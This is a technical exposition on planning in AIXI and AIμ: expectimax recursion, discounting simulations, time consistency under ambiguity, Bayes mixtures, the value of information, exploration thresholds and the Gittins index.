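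### Simulations with AIμ

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting on an agent that knows its environment, so errors in its beliefs could not affect the results. The agent could take a reward of 4 at any time, or get 1,000 by choosing the other action six times in a row, with no reward along the way. Over 200 cycles, always taking the small reward gave 792 and always going for the large one gave 33,000. The agent planned by sampling possible futures up to seven or ten cycles ahead. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one the agent had planned a cycle earlier.

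| Discount | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma\le 0.4$ | Always the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric, $\gamma\ge 0.6$ | Always the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1.8$ | Always the small reward, while planning for the large one | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa>1.8$ | Always the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power, $\beta=1.01$ | Small reward for about 100 cycles, then increasingly the large one | 15,412 | 0 |

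At $\gamma=0.5$ the geometric agent switched erratically between the two rewards, probably because their discounted values were too close for the sampling to distinguish. At $\kappa=1.8$ the hyperbolic agent planned in every cycle to take the small reward once more and then start on the six steps, but it never started them. At lower values of $\kappa$ it took the small reward without planning anything else.

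These patterns agree with the theorem, but the numbers don't fit the formulas that Lamont and colleagues state. A larger $\kappa$ should make an agent more short-sighted, but it made theirs more far-sighted. At $\kappa=1.8$, the large reward has a discounted value of $1000/(1+5\cdot 1.8)=100$ and ten small ones total about 9, so an exact planner would start on the six steps at once. It would also do so with the power discount, under which the large reward is worth about 164 in the first cycle and seven small ones about 10. Something other than the stated weights, perhaps the sampling or a different formula in the code, must have made these agents prefer the small reward. So the simulations illustrate procrastination and a growing horizon, but are poor evidence about which values of $\kappa$ or $\beta$ produce them.

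## Computing the best action by looking ahead

Given an environment $\mu$ and a last cycle $m$, an agent could find its best policy by listing every policy and comparing their values, as in the table for the two levers. This soon becomes impossible as the number of cycles grows. With two actions, two possible percepts and 20 cycles, a policy must specify an action for each of $1+2+4+\cdots+2^{19}=1{,}048{,}575$ sequences of past percepts, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}575}$ policies, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Working backwards from the last cycle gives the same answer with far less calculation.

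### Working backwards from the last cycle

In the last cycle only one reward remains, so the agent should take the action with the highest expected reward. In the cycle before, it can work out what it will do after each possible percept and how much reward to expect from that. It adds this amount to the immediate reward, averages over the percepts, and takes the action with the highest average. The same step works for every earlier cycle.

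Write $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ for the highest value any policy achieves from the history $h_{<t}$ on, and $V^*_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)$ for the highest value if the next action is $a_t$. Then

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\bigl[r_t+V^*_\mu(h_{1:t})\bigr],\qquad V^*_\mu(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}V^*_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)$$

The starting point is $V^*_\mu(h_{1:m})=0$, since no rewards come after cycle $m$.

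In the two-round lever example, with a probability of 0.4 for state G, the second round comes first:

| After the first round | Probability of G | Safe lever | Risky lever | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pull paid 0.5 | 0.4 | **0.5** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Risky pull paid 1 | 1 | 0.5 | **1** | 1 |
| Risky pull paid 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first round, the safe lever is worth $0.5+0.5=1$ and the risky lever is worth $0.4\cdot(1+1)+0.6\cdot(0+0.5)=1.1$. The agent therefore tries the risky lever and achieves the adaptive policy's value of 1.1. An agent that considered only the next reward would compare 0.5 with 0.4, pull the safe lever both times and get a total of 1.

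Hutter writes in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* that considering only the next reward is optimal when the agent's actions affect neither later percepts nor later losses. An example is the daily choice between an umbrella and sunglasses.

### The alternating formula

Substituting the recursion into itself until it reaches cycle $m$ gives the alternating maxima and sums of AIXI's formula, with the known $\mu$ in place of the sum over programs:

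$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\mu(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,\|\,a_{t:m})$$

The last factor is the product of the percept probabilities from the separate cycles. The substitution works because the probabilities in each cycle add up to 1, so averaging over later percepts leaves the earlier rewards unchanged. This calculation is called expectimax because it alternates expectations and maxima. If the environment is an opponent in a game like chess who always makes the reply worst for the agent, each sum reduces to a minimum, and AIμ plays what Hutter calls a minimax strategy.

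The order of the operators reflects what the agent knows when it acts. If both maxima came first, as in $\max_{a_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_1}\sum_{e_2}$, the agent would have to choose both pulls before seeing any reward. The best fixed sequence is two safe pulls, worth 1. If the averaging over states came before both maxima, the agent would choose its pulls already knowing the state. It would get 2 in state G and 1 in state B, an average of $0.4\cdot 2+0.6\cdot 1=1.4$. The correct value is 1.1, so seeing the first reward before the second pull adds 0.1, and knowing the state from the start would add another 0.3.

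If the agent's life has no last cycle, the recursion has no starting point. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) instead takes the limit of the discounted values as the agent looks further and further ahead. In practice, the agent can stop at a cycle after which the discount weights add up to almost nothing.

### Why planning once and choosing each time agree

By Hutter's equivalence theorem, an agent that applies this formula in every cycle takes the same actions as one that chooses a whole policy at the start, provided that both use the same probabilities and the same fixed $m$ and break ties the same way.

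The levers show why this is true. Suppose the first pull is risky. A rule for the second pull assigns a lever to each possible first reward, and its expected total is

$$0.4\,(1+x)+0.6\,(0+y)$$

Here $x$ is the second reward in state G, which is 1 if the rule repeats the risky pull after a 1 and 0.5 if it switches. Similarly, $y$ is 0 if the rule repeats the risky pull after a 0 and 0.5 if it switches. The choice after a 1 affects only the first term and the choice after a 0 only the second, so the agent can maximise each term separately, getting 0.8 and 0.3, instead of comparing all four rules.

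Seeing the first reward doesn't change these choices. After a reward of 1, only the first term matters, and Bayes' rule divides it by 0.4, the probability of that reward. This leaves $1+x$, which the same $x$ maximises. A longer problem has a separate term for each history, so the agent can again maximise each branch separately, and its plan will still be best when it reaches that branch.

The two methods may still give different actions for histories that never occur. Two of the 16 complete lever policies have the value 1.1, and they differ only in what they would do after a safe first pull, which neither makes. Leike and Hutter call a policy optimal only if it achieves the highest value after every history. This excludes the policy that would follow a safe pull with a risky one, because the risky second pull would be worth 0.4 and a safe one 0.5.

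### Whole histories as states

Bellman's equations have the same form as the recursion, with states in place of histories. They are most useful for a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state $s$ and the action $a$. If the reward depends on the new state $s'$, the equations are

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s')+V_{t+1}(s')\bigr]$$

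Hutter matches the expectimax recursion to the Bellman equation term by term, treating each complete history as a state. A history can lead only to histories that extend it by the chosen action and one percept. The probability of each transition is the probability of the new percept given the history and the action.

This translation loses the main practical advantage of Bellman's method. Suppose the latest percept were the whole state, with two possible percepts, two actions and 20 cycles. Many paths would lead to the same state, but the agent would calculate that state's value only once per cycle, so the calculation would take about $20\cdot2\cdot2\cdot2=160$ products. When states are histories, only one path leads to each state, so the agent can't reuse a state's value across paths.

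In return, AIμ can handle environments whose rules change over time or whose state the agent can't fully observe. For example, before a third round with the levers, an agent that pulled the risky lever and then the safe one has just received 0.5, whichever state the world is in. Its best third pull depends on the reward it got from the risky lever in the first round, which it can't tell from the latest percept alone.

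For the levers, the agent would only need to remember whether the risky lever is untried, known to pay or known not to pay. But Hutter sees no obvious similarity measure that would merge histories this way for all environments. He regards the Bellman form of AIμ as artificial, calling it "pseudo-recursive", and prefers the explicit formula.

One shortcut applies to complete histories when the environment consists of independent episodes, such as separate games of chess. The value then splits into the value of the present episode and the value of the later ones. The agent's current actions don't affect the value of later episodes, so it only has to look ahead to the end of the present one. If 20 cycles are divided into five episodes of four, it needs a tree of $4^4=256$ branches for each episode. An agent that is still learning the rules can't use this shortcut, because it may learn something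 in one game that applies to the next.

### The cost of looking ahead

Without such shortcuts, each cycle of lookahead multiplies the number of branches by the number of actions times the number of percepts. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the time for a full calculation as on the order of $|\mathcal A\times\mathcal E|^m$, where $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal E$ are the sets of actions and percepts and $m$ is the number of cycles. With two actions and two percepts, 20 cycles give $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$, branches. At a billion branches per second, 20 cycles would take about 18 minutes and 40 cycles about 38 million years.

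A general method that avoids this growth seems unlikely. Leike and Hutter cite a result about problems in which, as with the levers, a hidden state never changes and actions only reveal information about it. Deciding whether some policy in such a problem exceeds a given value is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for this would give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows of such a method.

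Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced the full calculation with sampling. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, simulates many possible futures. At each step of a simulation, it draws one percept from its model instead of averaging over all possible percepts. Once a simulation goes beyond the part of the tree already explored, the agent chooses actions at random until the horizon. It then averages the total rewards that followed each action. With enough simulations these averages converge to the true values, but in a large problem the agent may have to act long before that happens.

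Exact ties cause a different problem, even with unlimited time. Suppose the safe lever pays 0.5 and a program can calculate the expected reward of the other lever to as many decimal places as required. If that reward is also exactly 0.5, the program may go on calculating digits forever without establishing that the levers are equally good. Leike and Hutter show that, for a known computable environment, there is always a computable policy whose value is within any fixed margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. For the exact optimum, they guarantee only a policy that a program can find in the limit. This matters little in practice, because an agent that chooses between nearly equal actions loses almost nothing. (Computing AIXI is harder still.)

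### When the best plan doesn't survive new information

An agent can maximise branch by branch because expected utility is a sum with a separate term for each history. Rules that judge a plan by its worst case don't generally have this property. Ellsberg's urn again provides an example. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. The agent wins if the ball is yellow, and otherwise bets on red or black and wins if the bet is right. Winning has a utility of 1, and the agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility across all possible proportions.

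Let $b$ be the proportion of black balls in the urn, which can be anything from 0 to ⅔. Since yellow always wins, the two plans amount to Ellsberg's bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", whose lowest expected utilities are ⅔ and ⅓. So the agent plans to bet on black. Once it hears "not yellow", the probability of black is $b/(⅓+b)$, which may be as low as 0, while the probability of red is at least ⅓. Now the agent prefers red:

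| Lowest probability of winning | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | **2/3** | 1/3 |
| After hearing "not yellow" | 0 | **1/3** |

Before the draw, a low $b$ makes a bet on black less likely to win but makes a yellow ball more likely, and the two effects cancel. After "not yellow", only the first effect remains. Adding up the worst case of each branch would value the plan to bet on black at 0 instead of ⅔, because it would assume an urn without black balls in one branch and an urn without yellow balls in the other. An agent with a single estimate of $b$ avoids this conflict, because it prefers black if its estimate is above ⅓ and red if it is below ⅓, both before the draw and after hearing "not yellow".

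Rules other than worst-case ones have the same problem. Suppose the agent now loses if the ball is yellow. Most people would then bet on red, whose probability of ⅓ is known. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) point out (using the same urn with different colours) that once the agent learns the ball is not yellow, its remaining choices are identical whether yellow would have won or lost. An agent that works backwards considers only these remaining choices, so it must make the same bet in both cases. Therefore, no rule for working backwards can reproduce the usual preferences in both cases.

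### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the possible responses with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home but knows that their song will make him want to stay. A naive chooser starts the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will still want to follow it later, so a naive Ulysses sets sail unrestrained and ends up staying on the sirens' island. In the urn example, a naive agent plans to bet on black but then bets on red, so it follows a policy that guarantees only ⅓ by its initial standard.

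A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. A sophisticated Ulysses, for example, has himself tied to the mast. With the urn, a sophisticated agent knows that it will bet on red after hearing "not yellow", so it would rather commit to black beforehand. It would give up almost ⅓ of a unit of utility to do so, or to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that aversion to information is absurd and counts against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that rejecting free information can result from a trade-off that arises naturally when the odds are unknown. The agent's reason is at least understandable, since the information would lead it to abandon a bet with known odds.

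A resolute chooser sticks to the original plan and bets on black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what it means to prefer red, all things considered, and still choose black. If the agent cares about keeping to a plan, the description of the outcomes should include whether it did. This objection seems weaker for an artificial agent, which can store a policy and follow it without choosing again. But the designer then has to find that policy without maximising each branch separately, and a long problem has far too many policies to compare.

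Hanany and Klibanoff instead change how the agent updates its beliefs, so that it still prefers its plan when the time comes to carry it out. For the bet in which yellow wins, the agent could keep only the proportions with $b$ of at least ⅓ and update those. After "not yellow", black's probability is at least ½ and red's may be as low as ⅓, so the agent bets on black. For the bet in which yellow loses, it could keep only the proportions with $b$ of at most ⅓, and it bets on red. The agent's beliefs after the same evidence therefore depend on its earlier plan, whereas AIXI's depend only on its prior and its history. *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz, 2020) proposes a policy called wise choice, which also allows a rational choice to depend on what the agent did or might have done earlier.

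For an agent with fixed utilities, a time-consistent discount and a single prior that it updates by Bayes' rule, all three kinds of choice lead to equally good actions. The plan that looks best at the start remains best, so the agent has no reason to abandon it or to bind itself to it. The economist Peter Hammond based an argument for expected utility on this, showing that among sophisticated agents, only a fully Bayesian one can always carry out whichever plan looks best at the start. Brian Skyrms gave a related argument for Bayes' rule, that an expected-utility maximiser who plans to learn in any other way can face a sequence of choices that guarantees a loss.

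These arguments require sophisticated choice and assume a particular idea of consistency. Defenders of resolute choice reject the requirement, and Hill (2020) argues that consistency is usually formalised incorrectly and that the conflict disappears under a better definition. So Hammond's argument doesn't show that every other rule is irrational, but it does show that if a designer replaces the sums in AIXI's formula with worst cases, the calculation may no longer find the policy that was best at the start.

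### Sets of priors that allow working backwards

Some agents can be cautious and still work backwards. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, asked when an agent that judges acts by the worst case over a set of priors is consistent over time. They proved that, under their axioms, it has to update each prior by Bayes' rule and the set has to be rectangular. This means that if the agent takes the probabilities for the next observation from one prior and the probabilities for what follows from others, the combination is also in the set. The worst cases in different branches can then all hold at once, so the agent can calculate

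$$V(h_{<t})=\max_{a_t}\min_{p}\sum_{e_t}p(e_t)\,\bigl[r_t+V(h_{1:t})\bigr]$$

where $p$ ranges over the possible probabilities for the next percept.

The agent's set of priors for the urn is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" can be anything from ⅓ to 1, and so can the probability of red given "not yellow", but their product must be ⅓. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original allows every combination of the two, so the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1 even though the agent knows that a third of the balls are red. Under this larger set, a bet on "black or yellow" has a minimum winning probability of 0, while a bet on "red or yellow" has a minimum of ⅓. The agent plans to bet on "red or yellow" and sticks to that plan, but it has lost its initial preference for the bet with known odds.

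Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback and conclude that consistency is problematic in some settings. They also argue that the larger set represents the agent's preferences, which already reflect its reasoning backwards, and need not describe what the agent considers possible. This interpretation explains how an agent can know the number of red balls and still use such a set, but it doesn't restore the preference for black. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would be rectangular.

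Rectangular sets are natural when the uncertainty concerns each step separately. Suppose a lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which may change arbitrarily between pulls. Every combination of probabilities is then possible, so the set is rectangular. If the lever has one fixed probability $p$ in this range, the set is not rectangular. A bet that two pulls will give the same result then wins with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least 0.5. If $p$ can change, it could be 0.4 after a success and 0.6 after a failure, so the bet would win with probability only 0.4. AIXI's hypotheses resemble the lever with a fixed probability, because each is a complete environment that stays the same throughout the agent's life. A worst-case agent with such hypotheses would generally need to enlarge its set of priors, and so give up some of its guarantees, before it could work backwards.

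Other ways of being cautious face a similar restriction. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard monotonicity condition, agents whose preferences over time follow a recursion must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This means their dislike of unknown odds can't change when every outcome improves by the same amount of utility. The result excludes an agent that grows more willing to accept unknown odds as it becomes better off.

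## Acting well when the environment is unknown

The expectimax calculation needs the probabilities in $\mu$, which an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't have. Hutter writes in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that sequential decision theory "breaks down when the environment is unknown", as it is for someone driving a car. Whether this is right depends on what it means to know $\mu$.

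In the two-round lever example, the best policy is the same whether the 0.4 for state G is a real chance or only the agent's degree of belief. An agent that doesn't know the true environment still knows its own belief and can use it in the formula.

If $\mu$ expresses the agent's uncertainty, AIμ is a Bayesian agent in an unknown environment, and AIXI follows the same rule with a particular belief. But the agent can no longer be sure that its expectations match the true averages. It expects a total of 1.1 from the two rounds, but in state B it will get 0.5.

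In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), Bellman and Kalaba assumed that a decision-maker facing fixed but unknown probabilities starts with a prior estimate and treats it as the actual distribution until more information arrives. They used Bayes' rule to revise the estimate, and remarked that it was a reasonable rule but not the only possible one.

### The mixture and its weights

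The Bayes mixture $\xi$ is the weighted sum of the probabilities $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ over a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments $\nu$, each with a prior weight $w(\nu)>0$. Hutter also assumes that the weights add up to 1 and that the class contains the true environment. The results below hold for any class and weights that meet these conditions.

To predict the next percept, the agent divides the mixture's probability for all the percepts up to cycle $t$ by its probability for those it has already received. Each $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability of the earlier percepts times the probability of the new one, so

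$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w(\nu\mid h_{<t})=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

The expression on the right is the posterior weight of $\nu$ given the history so far, by Bayes' rule. The mixture's prediction is therefore the average of the environments' predictions, each weighted by that environment's posterior weight.

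For example, a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in another, and each environment has a prior weight of ½. After one success, the posterior weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the mixture, a second success now has probability $0.8\cdot 0.8+0.2\cdot 0.2=0.68$, which differs from its probability in either environment. If the second pull fails, the weights return to ½.

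Only percepts can change the weights. Actions enter the formula as conditions, so choosing an action is not itself evidence, though a different definition could make it so. Some percepts leave the weights unchanged. In the two-lever world, the safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 in both states, so the agent can pull it any number of times without changing the weight it gives state G.

The agent's posterior weight on the true environment $\mu$ is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight. Let $z$ be the prior weight of $\mu$ divided by its posterior weight. This ratio starts at 1, and each new percept multiplies it by $\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)/\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. The expected value of this factor under $\mu$ is the sum of $\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ over the percepts that have positive probability under $\mu$, which is at most 1. Hutter concludes that, with probability 1, $z$ converges to a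 finite value, so the weight of $\mu$ does not shrink to zero. By a standard inequality for such sequences, the probability that this weight ever falls to a tenth of its prior value is at most one in ten, whatever the agent does. But the weight need not rise to 1, because a false environment keeps its weight relative to $\mu$ if the two differ only in their responses to actions that the agent never takes.

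### One maximisation for learning and acting

The value of a policy under the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments. Let $a_{1:m}$ be the actions that $\pi$ takes in response to the percepts $e_{1:m}$. The proof takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}V^\pi_\xi&=\sum_{e_{1:m}}(r_1+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\\&=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\sum_{e_{1:m}}(r_1+\cdots+r_m)\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu\end{aligned}$$

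The same holds from any later history on, with posterior weights in place of prior ones.

The last expression is the expected utility of an act in Savage's table, with environments as states and policies as acts. The weights stay fixed at their prior values, so learning enters through the policies. A policy that responds to evidence can do well in several environments. The adaptive lever policy is best overall because it collects 2 in state G and still gets 0.5 in state B, which is possible only by reacting to the first reward. When the agent picks the policy with the highest weighted sum, it decides how to act and what to find out in a single step.

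No policy for the mixture can beat knowing the environment. If $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value attainable in $\nu$, then

$$V^*_\xi\le\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^*_\nu$$

because one policy has to serve all the environments on the left, while each environment gets its own best policy on the right. In the two-round lever example, the two sides are the 1.1 and 1.4 calculated earlier, so the agent should pay at most 0.3 to learn the state before its first pull.

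### What information is worth

Information has value to such an agent only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose one pull remains and state G has a weight of 0.4. Without further information, the agent pulls the safe lever and gets 0.5. Someone now offers a message about the risky lever, "good" or "bad", which is right with the same probability in both states:

| Chance that the message is right | Weight of G after "good" | Expected reward with the message | Value of the message |
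|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the middle row, the message is "good" and the lever is good with probability $0.4\cdot 0.8=0.32$. The message is "bad" with probability 0.56, and the agent then takes the safe lever for 0.5. The expected reward is therefore $0.32+0.56\cdot 0.5=0.6$. A message that is right 55% of the time changes the agent's belief, but not enough to make it switch levers, so the message is worthless. So is any message that is right between 40% and 60% of the time. A message that is right less than 40% of the time is useful again, because the agent can do the opposite of what it suggests.

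The value of the message is never negative, because the agent could always ignore it and follow its earlier plan. This assumes that the message is free and that receiving it changes nothing else in the environment. The worst-case agent in the urn example could also ignore the message, but it can't rely on itself to do so. A Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem, because it will still agree with its plan after the message arrives.

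An agent that must pay for information has to decide how much to gather. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied a decision-maker who can, at each stage, either stop and take a definite action or pay to continue sampling. Sampling and acting are separate steps in their problem, whereas pulling one of the levers earns a reward and may also reveal the state.

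### When trying the risky lever pays

Let $p$ be the weight of state G and $m$ the number of rounds left. Always pulling the safe lever earns $m/2$. If the agent pulls the risky lever first, it finds out the state at once. In state G it gets 1 and stays with the lever, for a total of $m$. In state B it gets 0 and switches to the safe lever, for a total of $(m-1)/2$. The advantage of trying is therefore

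$$p\,m+(1-p)\,\frac{m-1}{2}-\frac{m}{2}=\frac{p(m+1)-1}{2}$$

which is positive exactly when

$$p>\frac{1}{m+1}$$

The agent can't gain by postponing the trial, because a safe pull leaves $p$ unchanged and uses up a round. After $k$ safe pulls, the trial's advantage is only $[p(m-k+1)-1]/2$.

With $p=0.2$, the agent should try the risky lever when it has nine rounds, but not when it has one or two:

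| Rounds $m$ | Threshold for $p$ | Risky lever first | Always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | **0.5** |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.8 | **1.0** |
| 9 | 1/10 | **5.0** | 4.5 |

In every row, the trial lowers the expected reward of the first round by 0.3. It also has a 0.2 chance of raising the reward by 0.5 in each later round, which adds nothing to the expected total with one round, 0.1 with two and 0.8 with nine. Some learning algorithms add an artificial bonus to the reward for unfamiliar actions, but the Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need one because its expected total already includes the later benefit of what it learns. The trial can still reduce the actual total, as in state B, where the agent with nine rounds gets 4 instead of 4.5.

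An agent that maximises only the next reward compares $p$ with 0.5, however many rounds are left. With $p=0.2$ it pulls the safe lever nine times. It learns nothing from those pulls, so it would get 4.5 even in state G, where 9 is available.

Planning further ahead is not enough to correct this. An agent that adds up rewards over all nine rounds, but plans as if its present belief will never change, expects $9\cdot 0.2=1.8$ from the risky lever and 4.5 from the safe one, and its threshold is also ½. To value a trial properly, an agent has to account for what it will learn from it. Expectimax does this automatically, because it updates the weights along each possible future. On the branch where the first risky pull pays 1, the mixture gives a second success a probability of 1 instead of 0.2.

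Certainty equivalence means replacing uncertain quantities with their averages and then planning as if the averages were certain. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto describe a form of it for learning in Markov decision processes. They quote a 1965 warning from Cozzolino and colleagues that if a very good policy looks bad at the start, this method may never produce the information needed to recognise it.

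### When experiments are pointless

Engineers who design controllers for machines with unknown properties face the same problem. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) traces the term "dual control" to papers that Feldbaum published in 1960 and 1961. In his account, a controller has to direct the process towards its objective and also disturb it enough to learn how it works. Ordinary adaptive controllers use only past observations when they plan, while dual controllers also take future ones into account. The agent that plans with an unchanging belief is adaptive in this sense. It would learn from a risky pull if it made one, but it doesn't take that learning into account when it plans.

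Sometimes there is nothing to gain from experimenting. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts Bar-Shalom and Tse's condition for this in systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost: certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the controls do not affect the controller's later uncertainty about the state. Sensor noise that depends on the state can be enough to give the controls such an effect, since the controller can then steer towards states where its measurements are less noisy.

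To see why this influence matters, suppose a screen displays after every round the reward the risky lever would have given, whichever lever the agent pulled. The agent will then know the state after the first round, so it should choose its first pull for the immediate reward alone. The threshold becomes ½ for every $m$, and an agent that considers only the next reward acts optimally. A person choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses is in this position, because they will see the weather either way.

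### Beliefs as part of the state

Bellman's method for Markov decision processes doesn't apply directly when the transition probabilities are unknown. Hutter points out that a mixture of Markov decision processes is generally not itself a Markov decision process, so the best action in a given state may change as the agent learns. For instance, the best lever to pull second depends on the first reward, even though nothing physical changes between pulls.

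Bellman and Kalaba solved this by making the belief part of the state. They built on techniques that Bellman had used in a 1956 paper on the sequential design of experiments. Let $s$ be the physical state, $b$ the agent's belief, and $P_b$ the probabilities that this belief gives to the next state. Written with rewards, their recurrence for $n$ remaining stages is

$$V_n(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s')+V_{n-1}(s',b')\bigr]$$

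where $b'$ is what Bayes' rule makes of $b$ after the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ and seen $s'$. The new process is Markov, because the pair $(s,b)$ contains everything the agent needs. James Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* developed the theory for Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities, and Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, calls problems of this kind Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes.

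A belief is a probability distribution, which makes it awkward to use as a state. Bellman and Kalaba showed that in favourable cases a few numbers can replace it. In their example, a controller tries to keep a quantity near zero while random disturbances of 0 or 1 push it upwards. The chance of a 1 is fixed but unknown, and the controller's belief about it depends only on its prior and on how many ones and zeros it has seen. If it starts with a uniform prior, then after $k$ ones and $l$ zeros it gives the next 1 a probability of $(k+1)/(k+l+2)$. The recurrence then needs only three numbers: the present quantity and the two counts. Although this is a founding example of adaptive control, the controller has no reason to experiment, because it can work out each disturbance from the change in the quantity, whatever control it applied.

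Counting also works for levers, where experiments do matter. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 with an unknown fixed probability, and the agent starts out considering all values of that probability equally likely. The first pull has an expected reward of 0.5, the same as the safe lever. With two rounds left, the agent should still try the unknown lever first. If it succeeds, the probability of another success is ⅔ and the agent pulls it again, but if it fails, that probability is ⅓ and the agent switches to the safe lever. The expected total is $0.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\approx 1.08$, compared with 1 for two safe pulls.

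Duff and Barto give the example of someone who must divide twenty flips between two biased coins to get as many heads as possible. A tree with a separate branch for every history has about $10^{12}$ branches. But the order of the flips doesn't matter, so it is enough to track four counts, the heads and tails for each coin. There are only 10,626 ways for these counts to add up to twenty or less, so a computer can solve the problem exactly in an instant.

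Adding physical states makes the problem much harder. In another of Duff and Barto's examples, a process with two states either stays where it is or moves to the other state, with unknown probabilities that depend on the current state and on which of two actions the agent takes. The agent's belief then consists of eight counts, which can take about 3.1 million combinations if they add up to at most twenty. Duff and Barto describe the growth as exponential in the horizon, which is true of the tree of histories, but merging histories with equal counts reduces the growth to a power of the horizon. Larger problems remain hard because that power can be as high as the number of counts, and a process with ten states and two actions has 200 of them.

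### The Gittins index

Multi-armed bandit problems have a much simpler solution. In these problems, the agent repeatedly chooses which of several independent levers to pull. The chosen lever gives a reward and may change state, while the others stay unchanged. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward with a geometric discount $\gamma$. Duff and Barto explain that each lever then has a number called its Gittins index, which doesn't depend on the other levers, and that pulling the lever with the highest index is always optimal. The agent can therefore solve one small problem for each lever instead of a large problem for all of them.

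The index is the highest rate of reward that the lever can offer up to some stopping time: the expected discounted reward until then, divided by the expected discounted number of pulls. For the risky lever, the best time to stop is right after a 0. The expected reward until then is $p/(1-\gamma)$ and the expected number of pulls is $1+p\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, both discounted. The index is therefore

$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}$$

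With $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.2$, the risky lever's index is about 0.71. The safe lever's index is 0.5, so the agent tries the risky one. The two indices are equal at $p=1/11$, which is also the threshold for an agent with ten rounds left and no discount. This agrees with Hutter's remark that a geometric discount has a time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here.

A lever with a low expected reward on its first pull can still have the highest index. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the safe lever are unchanged, but the agent also has two independent levers. Lever A always pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise always pays 0. Lever B always pays 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise always pays 0. A's first pull has an expected reward of 0.5 and B's only 0.2, but A's index is about 0.91 and B's is about 1.05, so the agent should try B first. Working out the whole tree confirms this, giving a value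 of about 7.87 for starting with B and about 7.77 for starting with A.

The method works only if the levers are independent. If one lever's reward also gives information about another, as with two levers that always pay alike, a number calculated separately for each lever leaves out the value of that information. The method also doesn't cover general Markov decision processes, in which an action moves the agent to a new state with different options. For these, Duff and Barto suggested an approximation that treats each action in the present state as a lever whose reward is the total the agent collects until it returns to that state. They gave no experimental results for this idea.

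### What AIXI generalises

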